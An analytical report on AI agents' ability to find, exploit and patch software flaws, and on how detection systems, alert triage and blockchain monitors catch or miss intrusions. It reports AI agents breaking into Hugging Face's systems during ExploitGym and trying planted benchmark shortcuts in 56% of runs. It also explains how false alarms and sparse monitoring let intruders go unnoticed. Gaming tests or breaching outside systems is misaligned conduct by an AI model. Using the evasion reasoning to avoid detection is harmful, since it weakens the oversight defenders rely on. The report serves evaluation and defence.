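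Tests with hints show that agents in EVMbench are poor at patching mainly because they are poor at finding flaws. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, hints raised the share of flaws fixed from 39% to 94%, and the share exploited from 63% to 96%. When told which mechanism was broken, GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of flaws but exploited only 76.4%, although the two scores cover different flaws. It needed further hints about the grading to exploit more than 95%.

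That can't explain the CyberChainBench results, because each contract has a single known flaw and the agent is told where it is. An agent given hints repaired about 90% of the flaws in one test and under 25% in the other. The hints may differ in value, since a description of the broken mechanism can come close to stating the repair, while a label such as "accounting error" leaves the agent to work out most of it. The checks also differ, since developers' tests cover the uses they thought of, while past transactions show how people used the contract. Running the same patches through both graders would help separate these explanations, but nobody is known to have done it.

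In CyberChainBench's patch test, Gemini's runs cost an average of $21.86 per contract, the most of any model, but produced only one acceptable repair. Low spending therefore doesn't seem to be the problem.

EVMbench also gives no credit for valid findings outside the auditors' list. This may leave some good detection work uncounted, but it doesn't affect patch scores, which depend on running code. For flaws on the list, the grader is quite accurate. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, GPT-5 accepted all 120 correct findings after they were slightly reworded, and 3 of 120 that had been altered to be wrong. When the researchers added text claiming that a wrong finding was correct, GPT-5 accepted 4 of 120.

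CyberChainBench's detection test is more likely to reject a reasonable answer, because the agent has to match both the function and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 named the right function in 50.8% of cases, but got both right in only 37.5%. Agents most often confused accounting errors with price manipulation, and the two can be hard to tell apart when an attacker uses a distorted price to exploit faulty arithmetic. An AI agent drafted the official answers, and human reviewers then corrected 141 inconsistencies in the functions and types.

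### Access control flaws

Neither test gives overall scores for access control. Huang and colleagues put 18% of their incidents, or about 97, in that category, but they don't report how often agents detected, exploited or repaired the flaws involved.

The category is also uncertain. Under the dataset's rules, a flaw belongs to access control if the contract fails to check who is calling, and to input validation if it fails to check what the caller supplies. The worked example, the $8.6 million theft from the token SafeMoon, seems to break this rule. The dataset lists the flaw as input validation, but the contract let anyone destroy other people's tokens because it didn't check who was calling the function.

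The scores for "easy" contracts are a rough substitute for scores on access control flaws, since Huang and colleagues give missing access control as an example of an easy case, but the group also contains other kinds of flaw. On easy contracts, GPT-5.5 scored 43.2% for detection, 39.8% for exploitation and 19.4% for patching. It scored higher for exploitation on "medium" contracts, at 50.5%, so a flaw that looks simple to a human reader isn't always simple for an agent to exploit.

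*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* reports that all 26 agents found a flaw in one audited project, and that the average detection score was 88% in two others. The paper describes these flaws as familiar patterns, such as missing access controls or simple re-entrancy. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited a missing check in Curves, a trading project. It made itself a manager, set the fees to zero and sold tokens at a favourable price, draining about 1.4 ether in 11 transactions. No agent exploited two other flaws in Curves, which involved how the project split fees.

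Agents did worse on two access control flaws among the 22 recent incidents. The first, much like the flaw in Cork, was in a function that only an exchange was meant to call, but the contract didn't check who the caller was. Only one of eight agents found it, and none found the second, which let an outsider initialise a proxy before its owner did.

The paper's cases support the claim that agents usually notice when an obviously powerful function has no access check, but can miss the flaw when finding it requires knowing how the contract works with an exchange or in what order its owner will deploy it. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that agents are already reliable at finding missing access controls. In all these cases, a stranger could do something that only certain accounts should be able to do. Neither test is reported to include a contract like the vault, which correctly checks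 that the caller has a certain role but gives that role a power it should never have had.

CyberChainBench's patch test replays past calls to the patched function. It would catch some of the overly strict repairs that GPT-4 made in the ACFix study, but only if someone had already used the permission that the repair removed. If a vault's guardian had never paused the contract, for example, a patch that removed the guardian's power to pause it could still pass.

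### Scores for newer models

The newest models with public scores for finding, fixing and exploiting flaws appear to be GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, in the June results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing but not repair. Current models can probably exploit more contracts than the June figures suggest, given that Claude Mythos Preview had already exploited all 12 of the newest SCONE-bench contracts in May.

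There is less reason to expect the same progress in patching. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the exploit score on CyberChainBench rose from 17.5% to 43.7%, while the patch score fell from 24.5% to 23.4%. GPT-5.2's patch score is doubtful, though, because a second table in the paper lists it as 17.5%, which matches 10 successes in 57 contracts instead of the full 94. With either figure, patching improved much less than exploitation.

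Audit firms have begun to publish their own tests. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes one that the firm Dedaub published on 27 November 2026, in which agents examined the code from eight of Dedaub's past audits without seeing the reports. Eight audits are too few for a precise score, and Dedaub may have a commercial interest in the result because it sells audits done by people. The reports are also an imperfect standard for scoring the agents, since human auditors miss flaws too.

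## How malicious code is detected and why avoiding detection was hard

In the KelpDAO theft, attackers infected a LayerZero developer's laptop about six weeks before they took the money. An agent that empties a contract on a test chain doesn't have to stay hidden, because nobody is watching. On a company's network, a working exploit can still fail if it sets off an alarm.

### What defenders look for

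The oldest kind of detector compares files with a list of known malicious code. It computes a fingerprint of each file or searches the file for a distinctive sequence of bytes. This method is fast, and it rarely raises false alarms because harmless programs seldom contain the same sequence. However, it only works on code that somebody has caught before.

Attacks on smart contracts show how serious that limit is. Many attackers deploy their own contract to carry out the theft. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on blockchain finance from 2018 to 2022, compared the bytecode of 155 such contracts. Exact matching would have recognised 23 of them, but only by their match to earlier contracts from the same incident, so it wouldn't have warned of any new incident. Looser matching, at 80% similarity, would have linked 18 incidents to earlier ones. *GenDetect* (2026) instead compares the financial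 effects of transactions, so two thefts can match even if their code looks different.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of harmful and harmless code. They score how suspicious each new item looks and raise an alert if the score passes a threshold. They can catch harmful code that nobody has seen before, but they also flag harmless code that shares its traits. *LookAhead* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2024) trained such a classifier on attackers' contracts, which tend to have few functions and move tokens often. In live use, most of the classifier's false alarms came from traders who exploit price differences between exchanges, because their contracts look much like attackers' contracts.

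A third approach is to watch what a program does when it runs. Security software on a laptop might detect a document viewer opening a command line or reading saved passwords. This can expose malicious code that looked harmless as a file, but only after the code has started to act. False alarms are common because system administrators do many of the same things as intruders.

A monitor that checks for one narrow kind of behavior can produce very few false alarms. *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts* (2018) describes a monitor for the kind of call-back behind the DAO theft. The researchers replayed Ethereum's history up to March 2017, about 100 million executions, and only 10 legitimate ones broke the monitor's rule. The monitor added less than 3.5% to the running time and could have stopped the DAO theft. *Sereum* (2018), which also detects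 re-entrancy, had a false alarm rate of 0.06%. Neither monitor would detect a guardian replacing the vault's code, because that involves no re-entrancy.

Large companies also collect events from laptops, servers and login systems in one place and look for suspicious combinations. A login from a new city or a large upload means little alone, but an analyst will take more interest if the same account does both within an hour. This method can reveal an intrusion in which no single step looks bad, but it depends on complete and trustworthy data. In the KelpDAO case, the corrupted servers sent correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so the tools had no mismatch to detect.

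### Twenty steps and a thousand alerts

Suppose an intruder needs 20 steps to get from the first laptop to the money, and each step has an independent 5% chance of raising an alert. The chance that all 20 pass unnoticed is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

The defenders therefore get at least one alert in 64% of such attacks, although any single step will probably pass.

Real steps are seldom independent, since the same product often checks many of them and the intruder uses the same tools throughout. Suppose the product can't recognise half of all intruders at all, and has a 10% chance of catching each step by the other half. The average is still 5% per step, but the chance of passing unnoticed rises to

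½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9^20 ≈ 56%

If the product always alerts on either all 20 steps or none, the chance that an attack goes undetected is 95%. Dependence between alerts can also help the defenders. If their detectors covered each other's gaps so that every attack raised exactly one alert, the average would still be 5% per step, but no attack would go undetected. The average detection rate per step therefore provides very little information about how many whole attacks succeed.

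An alert also has to reach someone with time to read it. A large company might log ten million events a day, nearly all harmless. A detector that wrongly flags 0.01% of them produces

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 false alerts a day

Reviewing 1,000 alerts at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people. The 20-step attack adds one alert on average. Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the base-rate fallacy, after work by Axelsson.

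Suppose the company has only enough analysts to check a tenth of the alerts, chosen at random. They then have a 0.5% chance of noticing each of the intruder's steps, and the whole attack goes unnoticed 0.995^20 ≈ 90% of the time. The false alarms have raised the intruder's chances from 36% to 90%, even though the detector recognises attacks as well as before.

Combining events can recover some of this loss. Suppose the ten million events come from 10,000 computers, and analysts investigate only computers with two or more alerts in a day. If false alerts fall at random, about 47 computers qualify. Even if all the attack's steps happen on one computer in one day, they produce at least two alerts only 26% of the time. That is much lower than 64%, but analysts could never read all the alerts needed to catch 64%. Checking the 47 computers is still better than checking 100 random alerts, which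 would catch about 10% of attacks. The real number of computers would probably be higher than 47, because false alerts tend to cluster in practice, and one program can set off dozens.

Companies also switch off alerts that keep proving false. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), these exceptions build up in detection rule sets and stay there. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that frequent false alarms wear down analysts' attention and make their decisions less consistent. It also points out that a missed attack and a wasted investigation do different amounts of harm, so the most accurate threshold isn't necessarily the best one.

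### Watching a blockchain

Blockchain defenders can sometimes see an attack before it happens. A transaction normally waits in a public pool until a validator puts it into a block. A monitoring service can copy the pending transaction, run it on a private copy of the chain and see whether it would drain a contract. If so, the defender can send a transaction that pauses the contract or moves the money to safety, and offer a higher fee so that it runs first. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Your Exploit is Mine*, tested a system called STING that builds the defender's transaction from the attacker's. It countered 54 of 62 past exploits, compared with 12 for a more general defence.

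STING has to see an attack transaction in time to stop it, and most no longer appear in the public pool. Many ordinary traders send their transactions privately to the firms that assemble blocks, so that nobody can trade ahead of them, and attackers also send theirs privately. *BACKRUNNER* (Shou, Ke and colleagues, 2024) examined 158 attack transactions from January 2023 to May 2024 and found that only 17 were publicly visible beforehand. If STING had its usual success with those 17 and none with the rest, it would have stopped about 9% of the 158. Ren and colleagues found private transactions in 44% of attacks on Ethereum in the first half of 2022 and 78% in the second half of 2023.

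Even a visible attack can be expensive to stop. Shou and colleagues set up a decoy contract on Binance Smart Chain and publicly attacked it for $3,000. At least six automated traders tried to get in first and made 189 bids in under 600 milliseconds. By the end, fees had used up 80% of the rescued money.

A better warning often comes from the attacker's own contract. *SEASONED* (2025) notes that the contract's bytecode is already readable while its deployment waits in the public pool. Even if the deployment is private, the code becomes public once it is on the chain, and the attacker may not use it immediately. *SoK* found a gap between deployment and attack in 56% of attacks, and Shou and colleagues found one of at least a second in 50 of 54. The two counts cover different years, and Shou and colleagues included only thefts of $100,000 or more.

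The time between deploying an attack contract and using it can be short. When an attacker took more than $3 million from the finance project Conic in July 2023, the attack contract had been on the chain for 36 seconds. LookAhead's analysis takes about 11 seconds on average, which would have left Conic about 25 seconds to use its emergency shutdown. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a program could just have done this in time, but a person would have been unlikely to.

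In Ren and colleagues' main test, LookAhead detected 86.7% of attack contracts and wrongly flagged 0.16% of harmless ones. In a separate timing test, it was fast enough in 92.8% of cases. It could not cover 13% of the attacks the researchers collected, because these had no separate attack contract to examine beforehand. If these figures are independent, LookAhead would give a timely warning of about 70% of all attacks (0.867 × 0.928 × 0.87).

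Ren and colleagues also ran the detector live on Ethereum for 23 days in 2024 and 2025. It examined 23,463 new contracts and flagged 129, of which 26 were used in attacks. For 24 of those 26, the warning came before the theft. In six examples the researchers list, the time between deployment and theft ranged from 96 seconds to seven hours.

About 80% of the flags were therefore false alarms, or at least never led to a known attack. These amounted to between four and five a day for the whole of Ethereum, which one person could check. The number of attacks LookAhead missed is harder to estimate. Security firms reported four attacks of the kind it was built to detect during the trial, and it had flagged all four, but a detector that misses a third of attacks would still catch four out of four about one time in five.

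Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation*, compared LookAhead with two other detectors. One was their own, FinDet, which translates bytecode into plain descriptions and has a language model judge them:

| Detector | Attacks missed | Missed when the type of attack was new | False alarms per 10,000 harmless contracts |
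|---|---|---|---|
| LookAhead | 35% | 66% | 14 |
| Skyeye | 19% | 51% | 34 |
| FinDet | 8% | 11% | 483 |

LookAhead did much worse here than in its developers' own test, perhaps because Liu and colleagues retrained it on different data. FinDet misses the fewest attacks but raises many more false alarms than Skyeye. In Ren and colleagues' live trial, about 11 in every 10,000 new contracts were used in attacks. At that rate, switching from Skyeye to FinDet would catch roughly one more attack per 10,000 contracts and add about 450 false alarms.

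The column for new types of attack probably overstates how well FinDet detects them. LookAhead and Skyeye had no training examples of the type in question, but FinDet's language model may well have been trained on text about it. Language models can also raise far too many false alarms. When Liu and colleagues simply gave the model the descriptions and asked whether each contract was malicious, it missed under 2% of attacks but flagged 57% of harmless contracts.

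*Survey on Quality Assurance of Smart Contracts* (2023) distinguishes monitors that watch a contract's transactions from those that watch its records. A monitor of the second kind could check after every call that the vault's deposits still cover what the vault owes. This would catch a theft by any method, including a stolen key, but the money would already be gone unless the check could cancel the transaction.

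### From a warning to a pause

Until recently, project teams reacted too slowly to use such warnings. In *SoK*'s data, 87 of 183 victims had a way to pause their contracts. Of these, 51 paused them within 48 hours of the attack, and only one within the first hour.

Pausing a contract after the first theft can still save money, because the thief often leaves some behind or shows others how to take it. Shou and colleagues report that in the INS20 case, the first attack took $2,000 and later ones took more than $692,000.

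To act within seconds, a program needs the power to pause contracts. Ren and colleagues suggest that owners could give LookAhead this power. LookAhead would then be the vault's guardian, and each false alarm could freeze everybody's deposits. It would also have to identify which contract to pause, and the victim was named openly in only 54% of the attack contracts in their data.

In the live trial, there were 103 apparent false alarms and 26 real attacks, a ratio of about four to one. If every warning triggered a pause, and every pause came in time to prevent the theft, automatic pausing would save money only if the average theft cost more than about four times as much as a needless pause.

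A time limit reduces the disruption from needless pauses. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) proposes a pause that ends automatically after a deadline and can't be repeated for a while. The staking project Lido's CircuitBreaker contract is similar. According to *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), Lido's governing organisation registers a pauser for each protected contract, and the pauser can stop it only for a limited time. The time limit also reduces the damage from a stolen guardian key, but a short pause may end before the team has repaired the flaw.

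### Why staying unnoticed took scarce skill

Liu and colleagues repeat a common remark in security that defenders must guard against every threat, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. This is partly reversed once the attacker is inside a network, because the attacker must then get past every detector at every step, while the defenders need only one alert that somebody follows up.

The intruder also can't see most of the victim's defenses. Even an intruder who owns the same security product doesn't have the victim's own rules, logs or analysts. The product also changes as its maker adds new fingerprints and retrains its classifiers, so code that passed one day may raise an alert the next. By contrast, a flaw in a smart contract usually stays the same until somebody upgrades the contract.

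Intruders also get poor feedback, since they may never learn that they set off an alert. Even if they knew about every alert, they would learn slowly. By the usual statistical standards, checking whether a code change had lowered the chance of an alert from 5% to 2.5% would take about 900 trials of each version, which would set off nearly 70 alerts in total.

Each of those alerts could expose much more than one trial. Defenders keep logs, so once they recognise a tool, they can search months of records for it and share its fingerprint with other companies. Operational security, or keeping the whole operation hidden, therefore gets harder as the operation grows. If an attacker uses the same code against ten companies and each has a 36% chance of missing it, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 28,500.

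Attackers who were good at avoiding detection needed to understand operating systems, networks and the habits of defenders, as well as how to write exploits. They also needed the patience to leave an attack alone when it wasn't safe to continue. Few people had all these skills, and much of the knowledge came from experience attackers had good reason not to publish.

### What each phase of an attack used to cost

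The best attempt to put prices on this work comes from Google DeepMind. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. The experts had to assume that a Google specialist of median skill did the work without AI. The researchers converted the working days into money at $500,000 a year and calculated each phase's share of the total:

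| Phase | Average share of cost |
|---|---|
| Researching the target | 19% |
| Preparing the malicious code ("weaponization") | 36% |
| Delivering it | 8% |
| Exploiting the flaw | 10% |
| Installing lasting access | 3% |
| Communicating with infected machines | 6% |
| Achieving the goal, such as stealing data | 18% |

More than half the cost came in the first two phases, before anything had reached the victim, so the victim's detectors had nothing to detect.

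The table gives no separate estimate for avoiding detection. Rodriguez and colleagues list it among the main difficulties of writing malware, so part of the 36% must be for stealth, but the rest is for making the code work at all. They also consider stealth especially relevant to installing access and communicating with infected machines, the two phases with the lowest estimates. Perhaps the attackers had already done this work when they prepared the code. The estimates measure working days, not how many people could do the work, and specialists at the level of Google's median are already rare.

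The framework was meant to show where AI might make attacks cheaper, so Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, now a very old model, on 50 hacking challenges. The company Pattern Labs had kept the challenges private, so the model couldn't have seen the answers in training. With up to 30 commands per challenge, the model solved 11 of the 50, including only one of the 12 hardest.

The model did best at operational security, succeeding in 40% of challenges, compared with 30% for writing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. The researchers suggest that the operational security tasks depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands, which the model often got wrong. The four percentages fit 6 successes in 15 challenges, 3 in 10, 1 in 9 and 1 in 16, which add up to 11 in 50. If that is how the challenges were divided, the true success rate for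 operational security could be from about 16% to 68%.

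## What tests show about writing exploits and avoiding detection

Gemini 2.0 Flash was better at operational security than at exploiting flaws, but the reverse is true of newer models. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was solving every task in a private set on finding and exploiting flaws, in every run. It succeeded about half the time on tasks in the same collection that required it to avoid detection, much like a model from the previous December. The evidence on exploit writing is stronger, because several teams have tested it on hundreds of known flaws, while the evasion scores come from a small number of secret tasks.

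### From a crash to full control

ExploitBench tests how far an agent can get from a known flaw to a working exploit. Cheng and colleagues report that Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, built it from 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many desktop applications. V8's developers have since fixed all 41. The agent receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself.

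V8 keeps a web page's data in a walled-off area of memory, called a sandbox, so that a flaw there doesn't expose the rest of the browser. An attacker usually has to get control of memory inside the sandbox, then outside it, and then of the program itself. Lee and Brumley divided this work into 16 capabilities, grouped into five steps:

| Step | What the agent has to do | Results by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
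| 1 | Make V8 run the faulty code | All tested models |
| 2 | Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | All tested models |
| 3 | Read and write memory inside the sandbox | Only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made progress |
| 4 | Read and write memory outside the sandbox | Only Claude Mythos Preview did so reliably, on over half the flaws |
| 5 | Take over the program and run any code | Mythos Preview, on 21 of the 41 flaws |

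Step 2 amounts to a proof of concept and step 5 to an exploit, so most models in the test could show that a flaw was real but couldn't exploit it. Mythos Preview had six attempts at each flaw, three of them with reminders to keep going or to finish in time. No other model reached step 5 in the standard harness, although one did so on two flaws with a proprietary harness.

The scoring doesn't need a human or model judge. For the early steps, the grader runs the agent's code on the flawed and repaired versions and checks whether the results differ. For the later steps, it repeats the exploit under several random memory layouts, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address will fail.

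One of Mythos Preview's exploits targeted the flaw CVE-2023-6702. It worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits depended on luck. Lee had once discussed the same approach with the person who wrote one of those exploits, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues note that real attackers may get only one attempt. An unreliable exploit is also harder to hide, since a failed attempt can crash the victim's program and leave a record.

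### ExploitGym and the intended flaw

ExploitGym covers a wider range of software. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions collected 898 repaired flaws from open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, so it starts at about the second step of ExploitBench. It must then run its own code on a separate target and retrieve a secret string, or "flag", that it can reach only with permissions it shouldn't have.

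Partial progress earns no credit. A language model also reads each successful attempt and rejects it if the agent used a flaw other than the intended one. In the two hours allowed, Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw. Opus 4.6 retrieved 36, 15 of them through the intended flaw.

The rule removed 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 successes, or 31%, leaving 157. The lower figure is the better measure of whether the model can exploit a particular flaw. But an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the full 226 better reflects the harm the model could have done to these targets. Some of the targets' usual protections were switched off in these tests, which made the tasks easier than attacks on well-configured systems.

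A model that is good at finding flaws isn't always good at writing exploits for them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was better than its predecessor at identifying flaws but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Older tests might not have revealed a gap like this. Epoch AI, a research group, found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, and that the difference between the two models was clearer on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

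An agent can also try to get a flag by attacking the test's infrastructure. In summer 2026, agents working on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up test that planted shortcuts around ExploitGym's hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to use them in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never tried.

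### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each model had five attempts at every flaw. If any attempt reached full code execution, the flaw counted as 100%. Otherwise, the score was the share of the 16 capabilities that the model had shown. Astra must therefore have run its own code in all 41 cases. Sol's score can include partial credit, so the share of flaws it fully exploited could be lower than 78.5%. For example, a model that fully exploited 21 flaws and showed half the capabilities on each of the other 20 would score (21 + 10) ÷ 41 = 76%.

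OpenAI warns that these scores may be too high, because the models could have learned about old flaws in training. In its example, Astra failed to exploit CVE-2023-6702, the flaw that Mythos Preview had exploited reliably. Astra then recalled another flaw, from 2024, that was also present in the old version of V8, and used it to run its code. ExploitBench gave Astra full credit, but ExploitGym's judge would have rejected the attempt.

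Astra's memory of old flaws would help a real attacker against outdated software, which is fairly common. It would help much less against a current browser, where those flaws are gone.

To test Astra on flaws it couldn't have seen, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%, according to launch figures reproduced by the security vendor Penligent. Astra's lead was much larger than on the older flaws, where both models scored high.

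The fall from 100% to 39.0% looks like a measure of how much Astra relied on memory, but it probably overstates the effect. OpenAI describes the newer result as a code-execution rate, and 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which isn't a whole number. The figure may therefore be an average over single attempts, whereas the 100% counts the best of five. If so, Astra's best-of-five score on the new flaws could be anywhere between 39%, if it always exploits the same ones, and

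1 − 0.61^5 ≈ 92%

if it has the same 39% chance on every flaw each time. The newer flaws may also be harder, since V8's defences keep improving.

Other results suggest that Astra's progress doesn't come mostly from memory. While working on the newer flaws, it found and used two zero-days, which it can't have learned from public reports. OpenAI also tested reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code, on 262 program files made from 19 privately developed programs. Astra fully solved 99.2% of them within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

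On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, according to OpenAI. These scores aren't comparable with Mythos Preview's 157 out of 898 because OpenAI used a later version with 869 tasks, kept it offline throughout, and limited tokens instead of time.

### Zero-days and hardened targets

Both benchmarks give the agent a known flaw, but FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, gives it a real phone, database or other current system and a goal, such as reading a protected file. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look, although some challenges use older software with publicly known flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

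| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it, based on factors such as the code's complexity and how closely people have already examined it. The predictions were poor. Sol did equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. There were only seven elite challenges, so a model that solves a third of such challenges on average would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

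Irregular's *FrontierCyber* cautions that scores are comparable only if the models ran on the same version of the test at the same time, because the software keeps changing. Sol's results support this. In an earlier report, it solved 19 of 197 challenges, just under 10%.

Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but OpenAI's own tests seem to contradict this. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to make the attack work on the official release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it took control of the operating system within 12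 hours.

Resources may be part of the explanation, since OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no internet access. The two companies may also define "fully hardened" differently. In one of Irregular's cases, Astra ran code inside a browser engine, but the browser's content sandbox was off, so a complete attack would have needed another exploit. OpenAI's browser result shows that Astra can produce such a chain of exploits, at least when it has a lot of time and help. Partly because of this evidence, Astra became the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

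The OpenAI experts tested whether Astra could break in, and their published account doesn't cover whether a victim would have noticed. FrontierCyber doesn't yet test this either. Irregular lists a possible extension called "detection pressure", in which the agent would have to avoid setting off certain alerts.

### Irregular's Evasion tasks

Irregular does test evasion in another suite, which it calls Atomic Tasks or Atomic Challenges. Each task tests one skill in one of three domains: network attacks, vulnerability research and exploitation, or evasion. These tasks are private, as were the challenges that Pattern Labs supplied for the Gemini 2.0 Flash test. Irregular says it was formerly Pattern Labs.

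Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Evasion tasks as requiring the agent to get past "existing security and monitoring tools". According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the agent had up to 1,000 turns per task, Irregular ran each task several times, and success meant retrieving a hidden flag. Irregular hasn't published which security products it used or how many Evasion tasks there are.

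These are the average success rates:

| Model | Network attacks | Vulnerability research | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, second report | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The series starts with GPT-5 in August 2025. Irregular's own post on that model gives no scores, but describes it as sometimes identifying the right approach and then failing to act on it. The post on GPT-5.4 has no scores either, so the table covers about nine months, from December 2025 to September 2026. Over that time, Evasion rose by three percentage points, while the other two scores rose by about 20, to the maximum.

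Sol's scores fell by four to six points in every domain between the two reports, even though the model was the same. Irregular doesn't explain the fall, but it had apparently changed other parts of the evaluation, since a companion test went from 11 scenarios to 10. GPT-5.5 and Sol, in its first report, were tested on 22 medium and hard tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex was also tested only on medium and hard tasks, and Astra on 22 tasks, but it's unclear whether the tasks were all the same. The safest comparison is between the last two rows, which come from the same report.

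Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows that success on the suite's hard tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late that autumn. The flat Evasion score is therefore not simply the result of a suite that can't register progress.

OpenAI has released newer models since September. On 5 November, *GPT-6 Cyber* introduced a model specialised in finding and checking flaws. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has its own section on cybersecurity, followed on 17 November. Astra's 52% is the latest Evasion score in this series, but it may not be the limit of what models could do in December.

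### What a few tasks can show

Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. It succeeded in every run in the other two domains, so the two tasks it never solved must be Evasion tasks. There must be at least five Evasion tasks, because with only four, Astra's average on them could not have been above 50%. If the 22 tasks were spread evenly over the three domains, about seven would be Evasion tasks.

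The number makes a large difference to what the 52% means:

| Assumed number of Evasion tasks | Average on those Astra solved at least once | Typical error in the 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 21 points |
| 7 | 73% | 13 points |
| 10 | 65% | 9 points |

The last column estimates how far the score would typically shift if Irregular had written a different set of equally varied tasks. The estimate assumes that Astra did equally well on every task it solved, so the real error is probably larger. With only seven tasks, Astra's success rate on evasion tasks in general could easily be 40% or 65%.

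Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because both face the same easy and hard ones. The precision still depends on the number of runs, which Irregular hasn't published. If there were seven tasks and ten runs of each, chance alone would typically shift the gap between two models by up to eight points. The measured gap of one point would then be consistent with Astra being anywhere from 15 points worse than Sol on these tasks to 15 points better.

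Evasion could therefore have improved moderately without a clear change in these scores, but a jump to nearly 100%, like those in the other two domains, would have been obvious.

The two unsolved tasks are also odd, because GPT-5.5 and Sol had solved all 22 tasks in the earlier report. Chance could explain this. A model that succeeds on a task only 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row in about 35% of cases, and will fail every attempt at two such tasks in about 12% of cases. Irregular may also have made some tasks harder or replaced them, which would fit with Sol's lower scores in the second report.

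### Networks with nobody watching

A real intrusion combines many steps. Irregular uses CyScenarioBench to test whether an agent can plan a whole attack and recover from mistakes. GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of the benchmark's scenarios. In the September report, Sol succeeded in 27% of runs and Astra in 59%, and Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

In its written assessments, Irregular was more cautious about stealth than about anything else. *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model did worse when it had to decide quickly, and concluded that its skills would transfer less well to attacks "where avoiding detection is critical". *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* again named operational security as a limitation, as did the first report on Sol. The report on Astra doesn't repeat the point, even though the Evasion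 score had hardly changed.

AISI runs larger simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In July 2026, however, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* noted that the institute's ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

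That leaves out the risk of detection, which could be large. If each step carried an independent 5% risk of detection, as in the 20-step example, an agent that completed all 32 steps would go unnoticed only 19% of the time. OpenAI's own ranges had the same gap in December 2025. In its addendum on GPT-5.2, OpenAI acknowledged that they lacked the defences and monitoring that might stop an intruder, as well as the clutter of a network in real use.

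OpenAI tried to measure stealth indirectly by testing how consistently a model could exploit web applications, partly because a model that needs fewer attempts is less likely to trigger detectors that look for repeated attacks. This is reasonable, but an exploit that works the first time can still set off an alarm. OpenAI has since retired the test because newer models score too high for it to be useful.

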